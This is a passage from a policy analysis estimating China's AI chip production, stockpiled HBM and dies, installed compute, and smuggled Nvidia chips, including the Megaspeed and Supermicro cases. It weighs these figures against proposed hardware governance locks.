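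CXMT has enough DRAM but lacks the equipment and experience to turn it into HBM. It runs three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and it is building more (Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026)). It began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, and The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that it had started small-scale production. In late October 2026, CXMT was still preparing for limited production by the end of the year. Volume output could follow in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. CXMT, a large and established DRAM maker, has therefore taken about two years to get from development to small batches with poor yields. People familiar with the company put it three to five years behind the leaders (Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT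 starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*).

CXMT also has little commercial reason to hurry into making HBM. Ordinary DRAM is scarce worldwide, and the company earned a gross margin of about 85% on its main business in the first half of 2026. Its prospectus lists no HBM project. Making HBM at a 25% yield would use wafers that CXMT could turn into more profitable products, though a government in an emergency could order it to make HBM anyway.

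### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by working out how many chips each source of memory can support.

The largest group is the 950PR, with 750,000 chips based on Huawei's reported shipment plans. Epoch AI thinks these chips use a relative of LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, which CXMT already makes in quantity.

The next 430,000 chips would be older 910Cs, which would use foreign HBM. What remains of the 13 million stacks that Chinese firms stockpiled before the December 2024 controls would be enough for 280,000 of them. HBM smuggled during 2025 reduced how much of the stockpile was used, leaving enough for another 150,000. Most of this memory is from an older generation that doesn't fit the 950DT.

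Chinese HBM from CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC, is enough for 240,000 950DTs. Smuggled HBM is enough for another 80,000. To estimate the smuggling, Epoch AI looked at the monthly revenues of CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors that allegedly sold restricted HBM to China. It counted all revenue above their normal level as smuggled HBM, and assumed that the HBM sold for $15 per gigabyte and that Huawei got 80% of it. Epoch AI calls this estimate highly speculative. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that public exposure had already closed that route.

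Taking a 950 as 0.5 H100e and a 910C as 0.8, the sources add up as follows.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, hoarded or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 344,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 880,000 |

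Nvidia's output for the year is about 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, and they provide less than 4% as much computing power. That figure rises to 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

Other estimates differ widely, even for past years. The Epoch AI newsletter *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cited 200,000 Ascends for 2024 and a target of 400,000 for 2025. Patel and colleagues called the 200,000 figure far too low, and their estimates for both years are at least twice as high. Epoch AI has since put the 2025 figure at about 800,000. Its total for 2026 matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million.

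Patel and colleagues had predicted that Huawei would make fewer than one million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. The difference comes mostly from the 950PR. Patel and colleagues mentioned slower memory as an option but considered it unsuitable for serving models at scale and for training leading language models, which learn partly by generating large amounts of text.

### Output after a full cut-off

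A dispute that led keyholders to withhold their signatures could easily stop the flow of foreign memory as well. Suppose the hoard is gone and all smuggling ends. At 2026 rates, Huawei's yearly output would be:

- chips with Chinese HBM: 240,000 × 0.5 = 120,000 H100e
- the same, plus chips with slower memory: 120,000 + 750,000 × 0.5 = 495,000 H100e

Without foreign memory, Huawei would lose about 44% of its computing power. The remainder would be between 0.5% and 2.2% of Nvidia's output, or 10,000 to about 41,000 H100e a month. Producing the 100,000 H100e for a training run like Grok 4's would take ten months at the lower rate, as in the hypothetical example near the start, and about two and a half months at the higher rate.

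Which figure applies depends on whether the 950PR uses HBM, and the evidence conflicts. Huawei calls the chip's memory HBM, under the name HiBL 1.0, and Tom's Hardware lists a 950PR card with 112 gigabytes of HBM. Epoch AI argues from a purported photograph of the chip that the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. If Huawei's label is accurate, the 950PR uses enough HBM for 750,000 chips a year, far more than any known Chinese production line could supply. Some of that HBM would probably be foreign, and output after a cut-off would be closer to 120,000 H100e.

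The 950PR's slower memory makes it an awkward chip for training. Pretraining, the first stage of a training run, handles text in large batches, much as a chip processes a prompt, so slow memory should hurt less there than in later stages, when the model learns from text it generates itself.

The 120,000 figure is also uncertain. According to Tom's Hardware, no Chinese manufacturer could produce HBM in volume as of late 2026. XMC has been building a line for 3,000 wafers a month since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed any output from it. Yet Huawei has been deploying the 950DT in large numbers since August, without saying who makes its memory. A paper Huawei is due to present at a chip conference in February 2027 (すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026)) may explain the design, but it might not name the factory. CXMT could be quietly supplying an earlier generation, since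 it has sent Huawei samples of HBM3, or Huawei could be using more foreign memory than Epoch AI assumes. If Chinese firms delivered only half of Epoch AI's figure, output of chips using Chinese HBM would fall to 60,000 H100e.

Patel and colleagues, by contrast, expected CXMT to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, or 200,000 to 240,000 H100e. They wrote before the reports of poor yields, so the lower half of the range from 60,000 to 240,000 H100e seems more likely.

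These figures cover only Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, which is a tenth as much as CXMT's. The rest goes to Alibaba, Cambricon and other Chinese designers. If their chips get as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei's do, the national total for chips using Chinese HBM is about 30% higher than Huawei's, or 155,000 H100e.

### Growth to 2030

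Epoch AI bases its projection for later years on SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM, which rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI treats each annual figure as the rate reached in December and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Most of the chips finished in 2026 therefore come from wafers started when CXMT's rate was still well below 30,000 a month. Together, these assumptions cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

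| Year | HBM wafers a month, year end | Huawei's output on Chinese HBM (H100e) | Output from all sources (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | very little | about 580,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 120,000 | 880,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 | about 350,000 | no estimate |
| 2028 | 100,000 | just under 1 million | no central estimate |
| 2029 | no estimate | about 4 million, optimistic | no estimate |
| 2030 | 600,000, all Chinese makers, optimistic | 12 to 18 million, optimistic | no estimate |

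The total for 2025 is Patel and colleagues' unit counts converted into H100e. The outputs for 2027 and 2029 are interpolated at a constant growth rate and are rougher than the rest. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 to 2028 also assume that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65%, and that memory remains the limit. If packaging or logic ran short first, output would be lower. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia's output remains more than 20 times what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM.

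This projection depends heavily on CXMT's yield. Raising it from 25% to SK Hynix's 70% would give nearly three times as many stacks from the same wafers. Packaging capacity is harder to judge. CXMT is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026, with a capacity of about 30,000 "units" a month. If a unit is a wafer, the plant matches the projection, but if it is a finished stack, the plant could package enough memory for only about 90,000 950DTs a year.

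A government could also increase production much faster than a company would. Patel and colleagues think China could make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafer capacity, once it had the tools to convert DRAM lines. Every 10 million stacks would be enough for two million 950DTs if a fifth of the packages failed, so China could reach Epoch AI's projected 2028 output early. CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024, and in 2025 it could still get equipment for the vertical connections from Japanese suppliers. The most advanced stacking machines are under export controls, but Patel and colleagues say older ones will do the job more slowly at little extra cost. A government that had not finished buying tools before the break would find it much harder to increase production this quickly.

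The amount of computing power a government can get from a fixed supply of HBM depends on which chip it makes. Huawei's next model, the 960DT, will carry 288 gigabytes at 9.6 terabytes a second (ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026)). It should have about twice the computing power of a 950DT but needs three times as much memory as the 96-gigabyte version of that chip. A government that mainly wanted computing power would get about 50% more from the same HBM by continuing to make the 96-gigabyte 950DT, as long as SMIC had wafers to spare.

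Epoch AI's scenario for 2030 is deliberately optimistic. It assumes that Chinese firms will process two million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30% of them for HBM, which would allow an output of 12 to 18 million H100e. Some other estimates put China's DRAM capacity at no more than 1.4 million wafers a month, which would reduce output to between 8 and 13 million H100e. The scenario also assumes that the Ascend 980 will have a 4-bit speed of 16,000 trillion operations per second and 384 gigabytes of memory, which is three times as much computing power per gigabyte as the 960DT is expected to have. Without that improvement, output would be only 4 to 6 million H100e. A faster chip than Epoch AI assumes would raise output in proportion, but the chip would also need more silicon from SMIC, and logic could become the bottleneck again.

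### Why more memory does not close the gap

Epoch AI breaks Nvidia's lead over Huawei's output on Chinese HBM into the amount of usable memory each has and the computing power each gets from a gigabyte:

- 2026: 73 times the memory × 2.7 times the computing power per gigabyte ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 times the memory × 9.1 times the computing power per gigabyte ≈ 100

The memory gap between Huawei and Nvidia shrinks as CXMT and XMC make more HBM and waste less of it. But Nvidia will be selling much faster chips by 2028, mainly the Rubin Ultra, so Huawei falls further behind in computing power per gigabyte of memory. Epoch AI assumes the Rubin Ultra will have 256 gigabytes, though reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. Nvidia's lead in memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text, narrows from 71 times to 32 times.

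Smuggling could not make up the difference. Epoch AI modeled a 2028 scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese firms supply to it. The smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion, an amount Epoch AI considers implausible. Even then, Huawei's output would reach only about 11 million H100 equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's.

### Enough for one run, too little for parity

One percent of Nvidia's output can still be a lot of computing power. At 40% of rated speed, 120,000 H100e running for a year would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times the compute used to train Grok 4. By 2028, at about 1 million H100e a year, five or six weeks of Huawei's production could supply the chips for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

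China does not normally use its chips this way. Blablová and Rahman calculated that a year's production of Ascend chips could in theory perform about 10²⁸ FLOP a year, enough for 20 Grok 4 training runs. They still judged it insufficient for leading models, because dozens of developers share the chips, much of the computing goes to serving users, and large Ascend clusters have run well below their rated speed. A government could deal with the first two problems by requisitioning the chips and concentrating them on one job, but the third would require better software.

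Making enough chips for a current frontier run would take longer. If the run needs 830,000 H100e, the size of the gigawatt-scale data centre Finke assumes, Huawei would need almost seven years at the 2026 rate using only Chinese HBM, or 20 months if the slower chips count in full. At the 2028 rate it would need ten months, but by 2028 a frontier run would need 13 million H100e if the requirement grew fourfold a year.

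Matching leading developers takes far more compute than one training run, because they train several models, test ideas that mostly fail, and serve hundreds of millions of users at the same time. Nvidia's 2026 output equals about 28 clusters of 830,000 H100e each. If Huawei were cut off and had to rely on Chinese HBM, it would need ten months to make 100,000 H100e, while Nvidia would ship about 19 million in the same period.

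## Parts and chips stockpiled before a cut-off

The ten-month figure is based on Huawei starting with no stockpile of foreign parts. When the United States restricted HBM sales in December 2024, Chinese firms had already stockpiled enough to support Huawei's production for about two years. Finished chips are even more useful in an emergency, because they need only a building and power. China has more finished chips than its factories make in a year.

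### TSMC dies and foreign memory

In 2024, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC, four years after American controls cut off its access to the company. It ordered them through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. If both figures cover the same wafers, Huawei paid about $170 a die.

The Sophgo purchases broke the export rules, but most of the memory arrived while firms could still sell it legally. The US Commerce Department announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Officials and the press had signalled for months that the controls were coming. Samsung, which had failed to win much business from Western AI chip makers, sold its HBM to Chinese customers who passed it on to Huawei. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 11.4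 million stacks, seven million of them in the four weeks between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million.

An Ascend 910C has eight stacks of 16 gigabytes each, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs if none failed in assembly. Epoch AI gets a lower figure by assuming that Huawei received 80% of the hoard and lost a fifth of its packages:

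- Huawei's share: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks
- used in 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each: 300,000 × 4 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5 million
- used in 610,000 910Cs: 610,000 × 8 ÷ 0.8 = 6.1 million
- left for 2026: 2.8 million, enough for 2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 280,000 910Cs

Huawei's share of the stockpile could therefore support about 1.2 million Ascends, or roughly 800,000 H100e. At the 2026 rate, Huawei would need almost seven years to make that much with Chinese HBM. These chips would need about 2.6 million logic dies, including those lost in assembly, since each 910B uses one and each 910C uses two. The dies from TSMC were enough for all of them.

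In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out by the end of that year and its stockpile of TSMC dies to run out within nine months. Epoch AI estimates that the memory will last through 2026. Huawei used these parts to keep selling chips. A government preparing for a break could have stored them instead, but it would then have had to keep making the Ascend 910C, because most of the memory doesn't fit newer Ascend chips.

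A cluster also needs switches and ordinary processors. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei used shell companies to have TSMC make both, and that TSMC made the processors on a 5 nm process, which is more advanced than the one it used for the Ascends. They think Huawei was stockpiling the networking equipment too.

### Notice before a control takes effect

The seven million stacks that Samsung shipped in December 2024 could go into about 700,000 910Cs after assembly losses, or 560,000 H100e. Because the rule came with four weeks' notice, Samsung could ship enough memory for more than four years of Huawei's output at its 2026 rate with Chinese HBM. A rule that took effect on the day it was announced would have stopped those shipments, but not the other six million stacks, many of which buyers had presumably ordered because they expected the rule.

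Chinese firms also stockpile chipmaking tools before a cut-off. Patel and colleagues write that new American controls usually exempt Japanese and Dutch companies, whose governments follow with their own controls about six months later or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese firms order years' worth of equipment from these companies, which charge extra to rush the orders.

A requirement to build governance locks into chips would give buyers much longer notice. Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates that, from early 2026, developers would need three to seven years to finish fully tamper-proof locks, even with generous funding and the chipmakers' cooperation. Replacing the chips in major data centres would take another three to five years. A government that expected to reject the locks could spend all that time buying chips without them. To prevent this, the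 countries that control the supply chain would have to limit sales of unlocked chips, or at least record who bought them, well before the locks were ready.

### Estimates of China's installed compute

In early 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates of how much AI compute China already had. In the first part of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria adds up every known source of chips.

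| Source of the chips | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A government that had fallen out with the keyholders could not rely on the rented chips, because the host country or the cloud company could cut off access. Without them, about 1.8 million H100e would remain inside China.

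Much of this consists of weak chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American limits on arithmetic speed, and Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington stopped the sales in April 2025. At 0.15 H100e each, they provide 224,000 H100e, almost half the legal purchases. They have plenty of memory bandwidth, though, and Zakaria thinks an H20 may run finished models better than an H100. China also has about 116,000 H800s, which match the H100's arithmetic speed but have slower links to other chips.

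Nick Corvino's part of *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total from the work its chips do. He estimates that running models takes 237,000 H100e around the clock. Since chips that serve users sit idle some of the time, he divides this by 55% to get an installed base of 431,000. He estimates that training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year, which would require another 128,000 H100e if training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilization. Together, these give a minimum of about 558,000 H100e. He then assumes that only 20% of the chips China has bought are working at any moment, since others are in transit, in reserve or waiting for a new cluster to open. Dividing by 20% gives 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's total.

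The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Dividing Corvino's 558,000 by 10% or 30% instead of 20% would give 5.6 million or 1.9 million. Corvino also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes idle chips. About 271,000 H100e are at work at any moment (237,000 running models and, averaged over the year, 34,000 training them). Dividing that by 20% gives only 1.4 million.

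Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) provides a better check. Its median estimate for smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, which it puts at roughly a third of China's total. That implies a total of about two million, close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside the country. But the two counts are not independent, because Zakaria takes many of his sales figures from Epoch AI.

### Official Chinese totals

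Chinese officials publish totals for "intelligent computing", which generally means systems for AI. The totals are in exaflops (EFLOPS), or billions of billions of operations per second. At the H100's 16-bit speed, one exaflop is about 1,011 H100e.

| Date | Official total (EFLOPS) | Equivalent in H100e | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million | Global Times |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million | CGTN |
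| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million | National Bureau of Statistics |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million | Interfax |

According to CGTN (2026) and a page from the National Bureau of Statistics of China, the March and June totals use 16-bit numbers. The figures in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* and Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году* fit the same series, so they probably use them too. If so, the total for the end of 2025 is slightly below Zakaria's count for chips inside China.

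The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gives an industry ministry figure of 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of 2024. Another Chinese report, quoted in Associated Press of Pakistan's *China's computing capacity projected to grow by over 40 percent annually*, gives 725.3 EFLOPS for the same year. The figures may differ because the ministry used 32-bit numbers, which AI chips process much more slowly than 16-bit ones. At the 16-bit rate, the two figures would convert to 91,000 and 733,000 H100e.

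The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reported that the March 2026 total was over 6,000 times the computing power of the Chinese machines on the Top500 list of supercomputers. This ratio is not evidence of a huge secret reserve, because most AI clusters never appear on the Top500. The list ranks machines by a test with 64-bit numbers and includes only those whose owners submit results.

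The official series also has an odd jump in late 2025. Interfax reports that the September 2026 total was 146% higher than a year earlier, which implies about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025. To reach 1,590 EFLOPS by December 2025, China would have had to install about 540,000 H100e in three months, nearly as much as Huawei produced in all of 2025. More likely, the two agencies that supplied the figures count different facilities.

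The growth since then, about a million H100e in the first nine months of 2026, is easier to believe. Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 H100e over the year, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI chips, so all Chinese makers together would produce around 800,000 H100e in nine months. Imports could account for the rest. If the official figures are roughly right, China had about 2.6 million H100e on its territory by the autumn of 2026.

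### Approved sales of H200s and MI325Xs

American companies may add to this stock. The US Commerce Department has approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's roughly comparable MI325X, according to congressional records cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory, so a full delivery would equal around 880,000 H100e, about as much as Huawei's output for 2026. The delivered chips would also be far easier to use for training than Huawei's, because Chinese developers already write their software for Nvidia chips.

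The 880,000 chips are best left out of China's surviving stock until there is evidence that they were delivered, not just approved for sale. Zakaria left these orders out of his count because nobody had confirmed them and they appeared to be held up by regulators. Buyers also need Beijing's permission. Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026) reports that the Chinese government authorised DeepSeek to buy H200s weeks after Washington had allowed limited sales to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

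### Requisitioning unlocked chips

No large cluster is known to use a multi-keyholder lock, so a government could requisition almost any AI chip on its territory today and expect it to work. These chips count as surviving stock, S(t), available from the first day. China's 1.8 million H100e are 18 times the number in the Grok 4 example.

The Chinese government already knows where most of the country's chips are. CGTN reports that more than 80% of China's intelligent computing is in eight national hubs, and that by the spring of 2026 a national monitoring and dispatch platform had connected 1.37 million petaflops (1,370 EFLOPS), nearly three-quarters of the March total. According to Global Times, the platform could assign work to only about 110,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If this figure is also for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 111,000 H100e, spread over many sites.

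Dispersed chips can run models that fit on a server or two, so a government that only wanted to use weights it already held could start almost immediately. A large training run needs many chips in one place. The Digital China Summit (2026) reports that China has 52 AI computing sites with more than 10,000 accelerators each, but the accelerators may be of any type. Reaching 100,000 H100e would take about 100,000 H800s, 130,000 Ascend 910Cs or 670,000 H20s. The H800s would be the obvious choice for training, but the government would need most of those in the country and would have to take them from their owners, move them and wire them together again.

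ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two imaginary countries, each with two million H100e of computing power. One has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, in a few purpose-built data centres. The other has about seven million chips scattered over several clusters. Most of these are old or designed for running models, and only 50,000 are the newest. According to the article, only the first country could train the next generation of frontier models. The second country's older chips can't use the shortest number formats, have slower memory and must send more data over the network.

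China's stock is more like the second country's than the first's. It would be poorly suited to catching up with the frontier, but China might still be able to use it to repeat an older training run. If the government built a cluster from only its H800s and its smuggled Nvidia chips, that cluster would be much better than the average of its stock suggests.

An agreement on locks would therefore have to deal with the chips already in use. Forecasting AI Futures lists several ways to do this. Owners could install new firmware, which is quick but gives weak security. They could fit locks to existing servers, which might take two to four years at major data centres and would still be less secure than building locks into the chips. Replacing or scrapping the chips would be very expensive. Governments could also ban further production of unlocked chips. The cheapest option is to ban only the development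 of new unlocked chips and wait until the old ones are no longer competitive, but this is slow.

### How quickly old chips lose their weight

A stockpile quickly becomes small relative to new production, because chip output is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028, so its entire 2026 output would equal less than a quarter of its 2028 output.

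The table below compares a fixed stock of 1.8 million H100e, Zakaria's figure for chips inside China, with the worldwide total. That total starts from the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI counts in early 2026 and adds only Nvidia's output. The 48 million for 2027 is interpolated at a constant growth rate.

| Date | World stock (H100e) | Share held by the old Chinese stock |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 20 million | 9% |
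| End of 2026 | 43 million | 4% |
| End of 2027 | 91 million | 2% |
| End of 2028 | 191 million | just under 1% |

Breakdowns would reduce the share further, though by much less. Zakaria does not subtract chips that have burned out. If a tenth of the stock failed every year, an illustrative rate, 1.3 million H100e would be left after three years, and the share at the end of 2028 would be 0.7% instead of 0.9%. Age is not yet a serious problem for the Chinese stock. The A100s that Chinese firms bought between 2020 and 2022 provide only about 3% of its computing power, while Huawei's Ascends and the smuggled chips, nearly all from 2024 or later, provide more than 60%. Repairs may become harder after a cut-off. Zakaria notes that Nvidia would not service clusters of smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers could fix them.

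The old stock becomes less important only relative to the frontier. It can still do everything it could before, and some tasks need less hardware each year. If the hardware needed to match Grok 4 halves every year, as in the falling-requirement example near the start, the requirement would fall from 100,000 H100e to 12,500 in three years. The stock of 1.8 million H100e would start at 18 times the requirement and, even after losing a tenth of its chips each year, would end at about 100 times.

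The amount of unlocked compute left in the world depends mainly on when manufacturers start fitting locks. If every Nvidia chip made from the start of 2027 had a lock, about 43 million H100e of older chips would still be unlocked, making up 23% of the world stock at the end of 2028. If locks were introduced at the start of 2029 instead, the unlocked stock would be about 191 million H100e. Most of it would be outside China, so an agreement that exempted older chips would leave the largest reserve with the United States and the countries that host American data centres.

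## Smuggled Nvidia chips and the Megaspeed case

A government without enough unlocked chips could try to smuggle them in from that reserve. Chinese buyers have done this on a large scale since about the start of 2024, so their smuggling can be used to roughly estimate the rate for M(t), the smuggled chips in a rebuild. The best-known suspected source is Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. The US Justice Department is criminally investigating the company, but as of early December 2026, nobody has publicly proved that its chips reached China.

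### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 were mostly Blackwells, the generation after the H100, and equal about 111,000 H100e. If all of them went to China, they would be enough for the Grok 4 example. Some may have been in storage or in transit, and in Epoch AI's model the number that reached China ranges from none to all of them.

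Megaspeed's declared business is renting out computing power. On 1 December 2026, Reuters reported on 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total (summarised in Mint's *Inside Megaspeed’s $13.3 billion AI deals*). That total includes advance payments, loans and amendments to earlier deals (Vedomosti's *Reuters*, 2026), so it is a poor guide to how much hardware changed hands. Reuters could not establish how many of the deals were completed, who used the chips or whether the companies had the necessary licences.

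Two of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Nvidia Chip Deal Alibaba Export Controls* lists a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both come to about $3.45 million a system, which suggests they are Nvidia's 72-chip units. If so, the 1,055 systems would hold about 76,000 chips, or 190,000 H100e. Both entries are amendments to an agreement to supply computing power from data centres abroad, so Apex was apparently paying to use the chips rather than to own them.

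### The investigations and Jensen Huang's testimony

In September 2024, an official from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia. Some of the Nvidia hardware there was still boxed, and American officials worried that Megaspeed would ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of a New York Times report.

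Commerce asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took the lead. On 23 November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and Apex on its Entity List, so they need a licence, which is rarely granted, to receive American exports (*US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). That was 26 months after the first inspection.

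Chris McGuire, a former White House export-control official, argues that the listing will have little effect, because Commerce did not extend it to foreign-made goods and Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) notes that such chips could still need a licence for other reasons. One is a new rule, discussed below, that restricts sales of advanced chips to Singapore and Malaysia generally.

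Singapore is investigating Megaspeed for possible breaches of its own laws. The authorities suspect the company of making false declarations about its server purchases, and they want to know whether servers it shipped to Malaysia went on to another country. They questioned Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed until August 2025, but did not find enough evidence to charge her. They barred her from returning to Singapore (The Korea Times).

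The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. China calls the accusation groundless, and the US attorney general said the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. On 1 December, he testified under oath to House members for nearly 12 hours behind closed doors.

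According to Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat who was present, Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied. He did not specifically say that they were Nvidia's. In prepared remarks quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, but that recent reports had raised more questions and Nvidia would keep investigating (Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026)).

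Those reports include Bloomberg's claim that a company linked to Alice Huang helped smuggle banned Nvidia chips to a data centre in Shanghai. Fernholz mentions the claim in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, and Senator Elizabeth Warren referred to similar reports in a Senate hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Bloomberg's claim is the most direct public allegation that Megaspeed's chips are in China, though Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

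### Other smuggling cases

The largest prosecution involves Supermicro, an American server maker. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a sales executive, a contractor and the company's co-founder, Wally Liaw, over about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million went on to China, where Alibaba obtained them, and that the defendants fooled auditors with substitute servers that carried labels from the real ones (Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*).

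Epoch AI dates the $510 million of shipments to April and May 2025 and converts the full $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100e. At the same price per H100e, the shipments in those two months would have contained about 29,000 H100e. At that rate, this one channel would take about seven months to supply 100,000.

The Korea Times reports that federal investigators in Texas broke up a ring in 2025 that had allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on shipments with those of a made-up company. This is probably the case Epoch AI lists as Hao Global, in which 1,776 chips are believed to have reached China. Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of illegally exporting 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, using forged documents that gave Japan as the destination. According to Tom's Hardware, 74 of the servers reached China. At eight chips per server, that is 592 chips, or roughly 1,500 H100e.

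C4ADS, an American non-profit that monitors illicit trade, describes three routes by which banned chips reach China. Chinese universities and research institutes buy them as part of larger equipment contracts, and C4ADS traced 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, bought this way between July 2025 and January 2026. Other chips pass through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia, where C4ADS found $13.4 million worth between 2022 and 2025. The third and largest route is purchases through shell companies (Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*). C4ADS counts only chips explicitly named in the records, so the real volumes could be far higher.

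### Estimates of the total

Public allegations up to the end of 2025 cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, by Epoch AI's count. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power. To estimate the total, Epoch AI discounts the allegations for error and for chips that never arrived, and then divides by the share of smuggling it thinks has come to light, about a quarter. A simplified version of the calculation looks like this:

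- half of Megaspeed's missing chips, three-quarters of Supermicro's and all the others: about 191,000 H100e
- allowing for 80% accuracy in the allegations: 191,000 × 0.8 ≈ 153,000
- dividing by a 25% detection rate: 153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 H100e. The 90% range is wide, from 180,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because the detection rate is uncertain. In the simplified version, a detection rate of 80% gives 190,000 H100e and a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million. Epoch AI bases its 25% detection rate partly on how often investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud, but those rates may not apply to chip smuggling.

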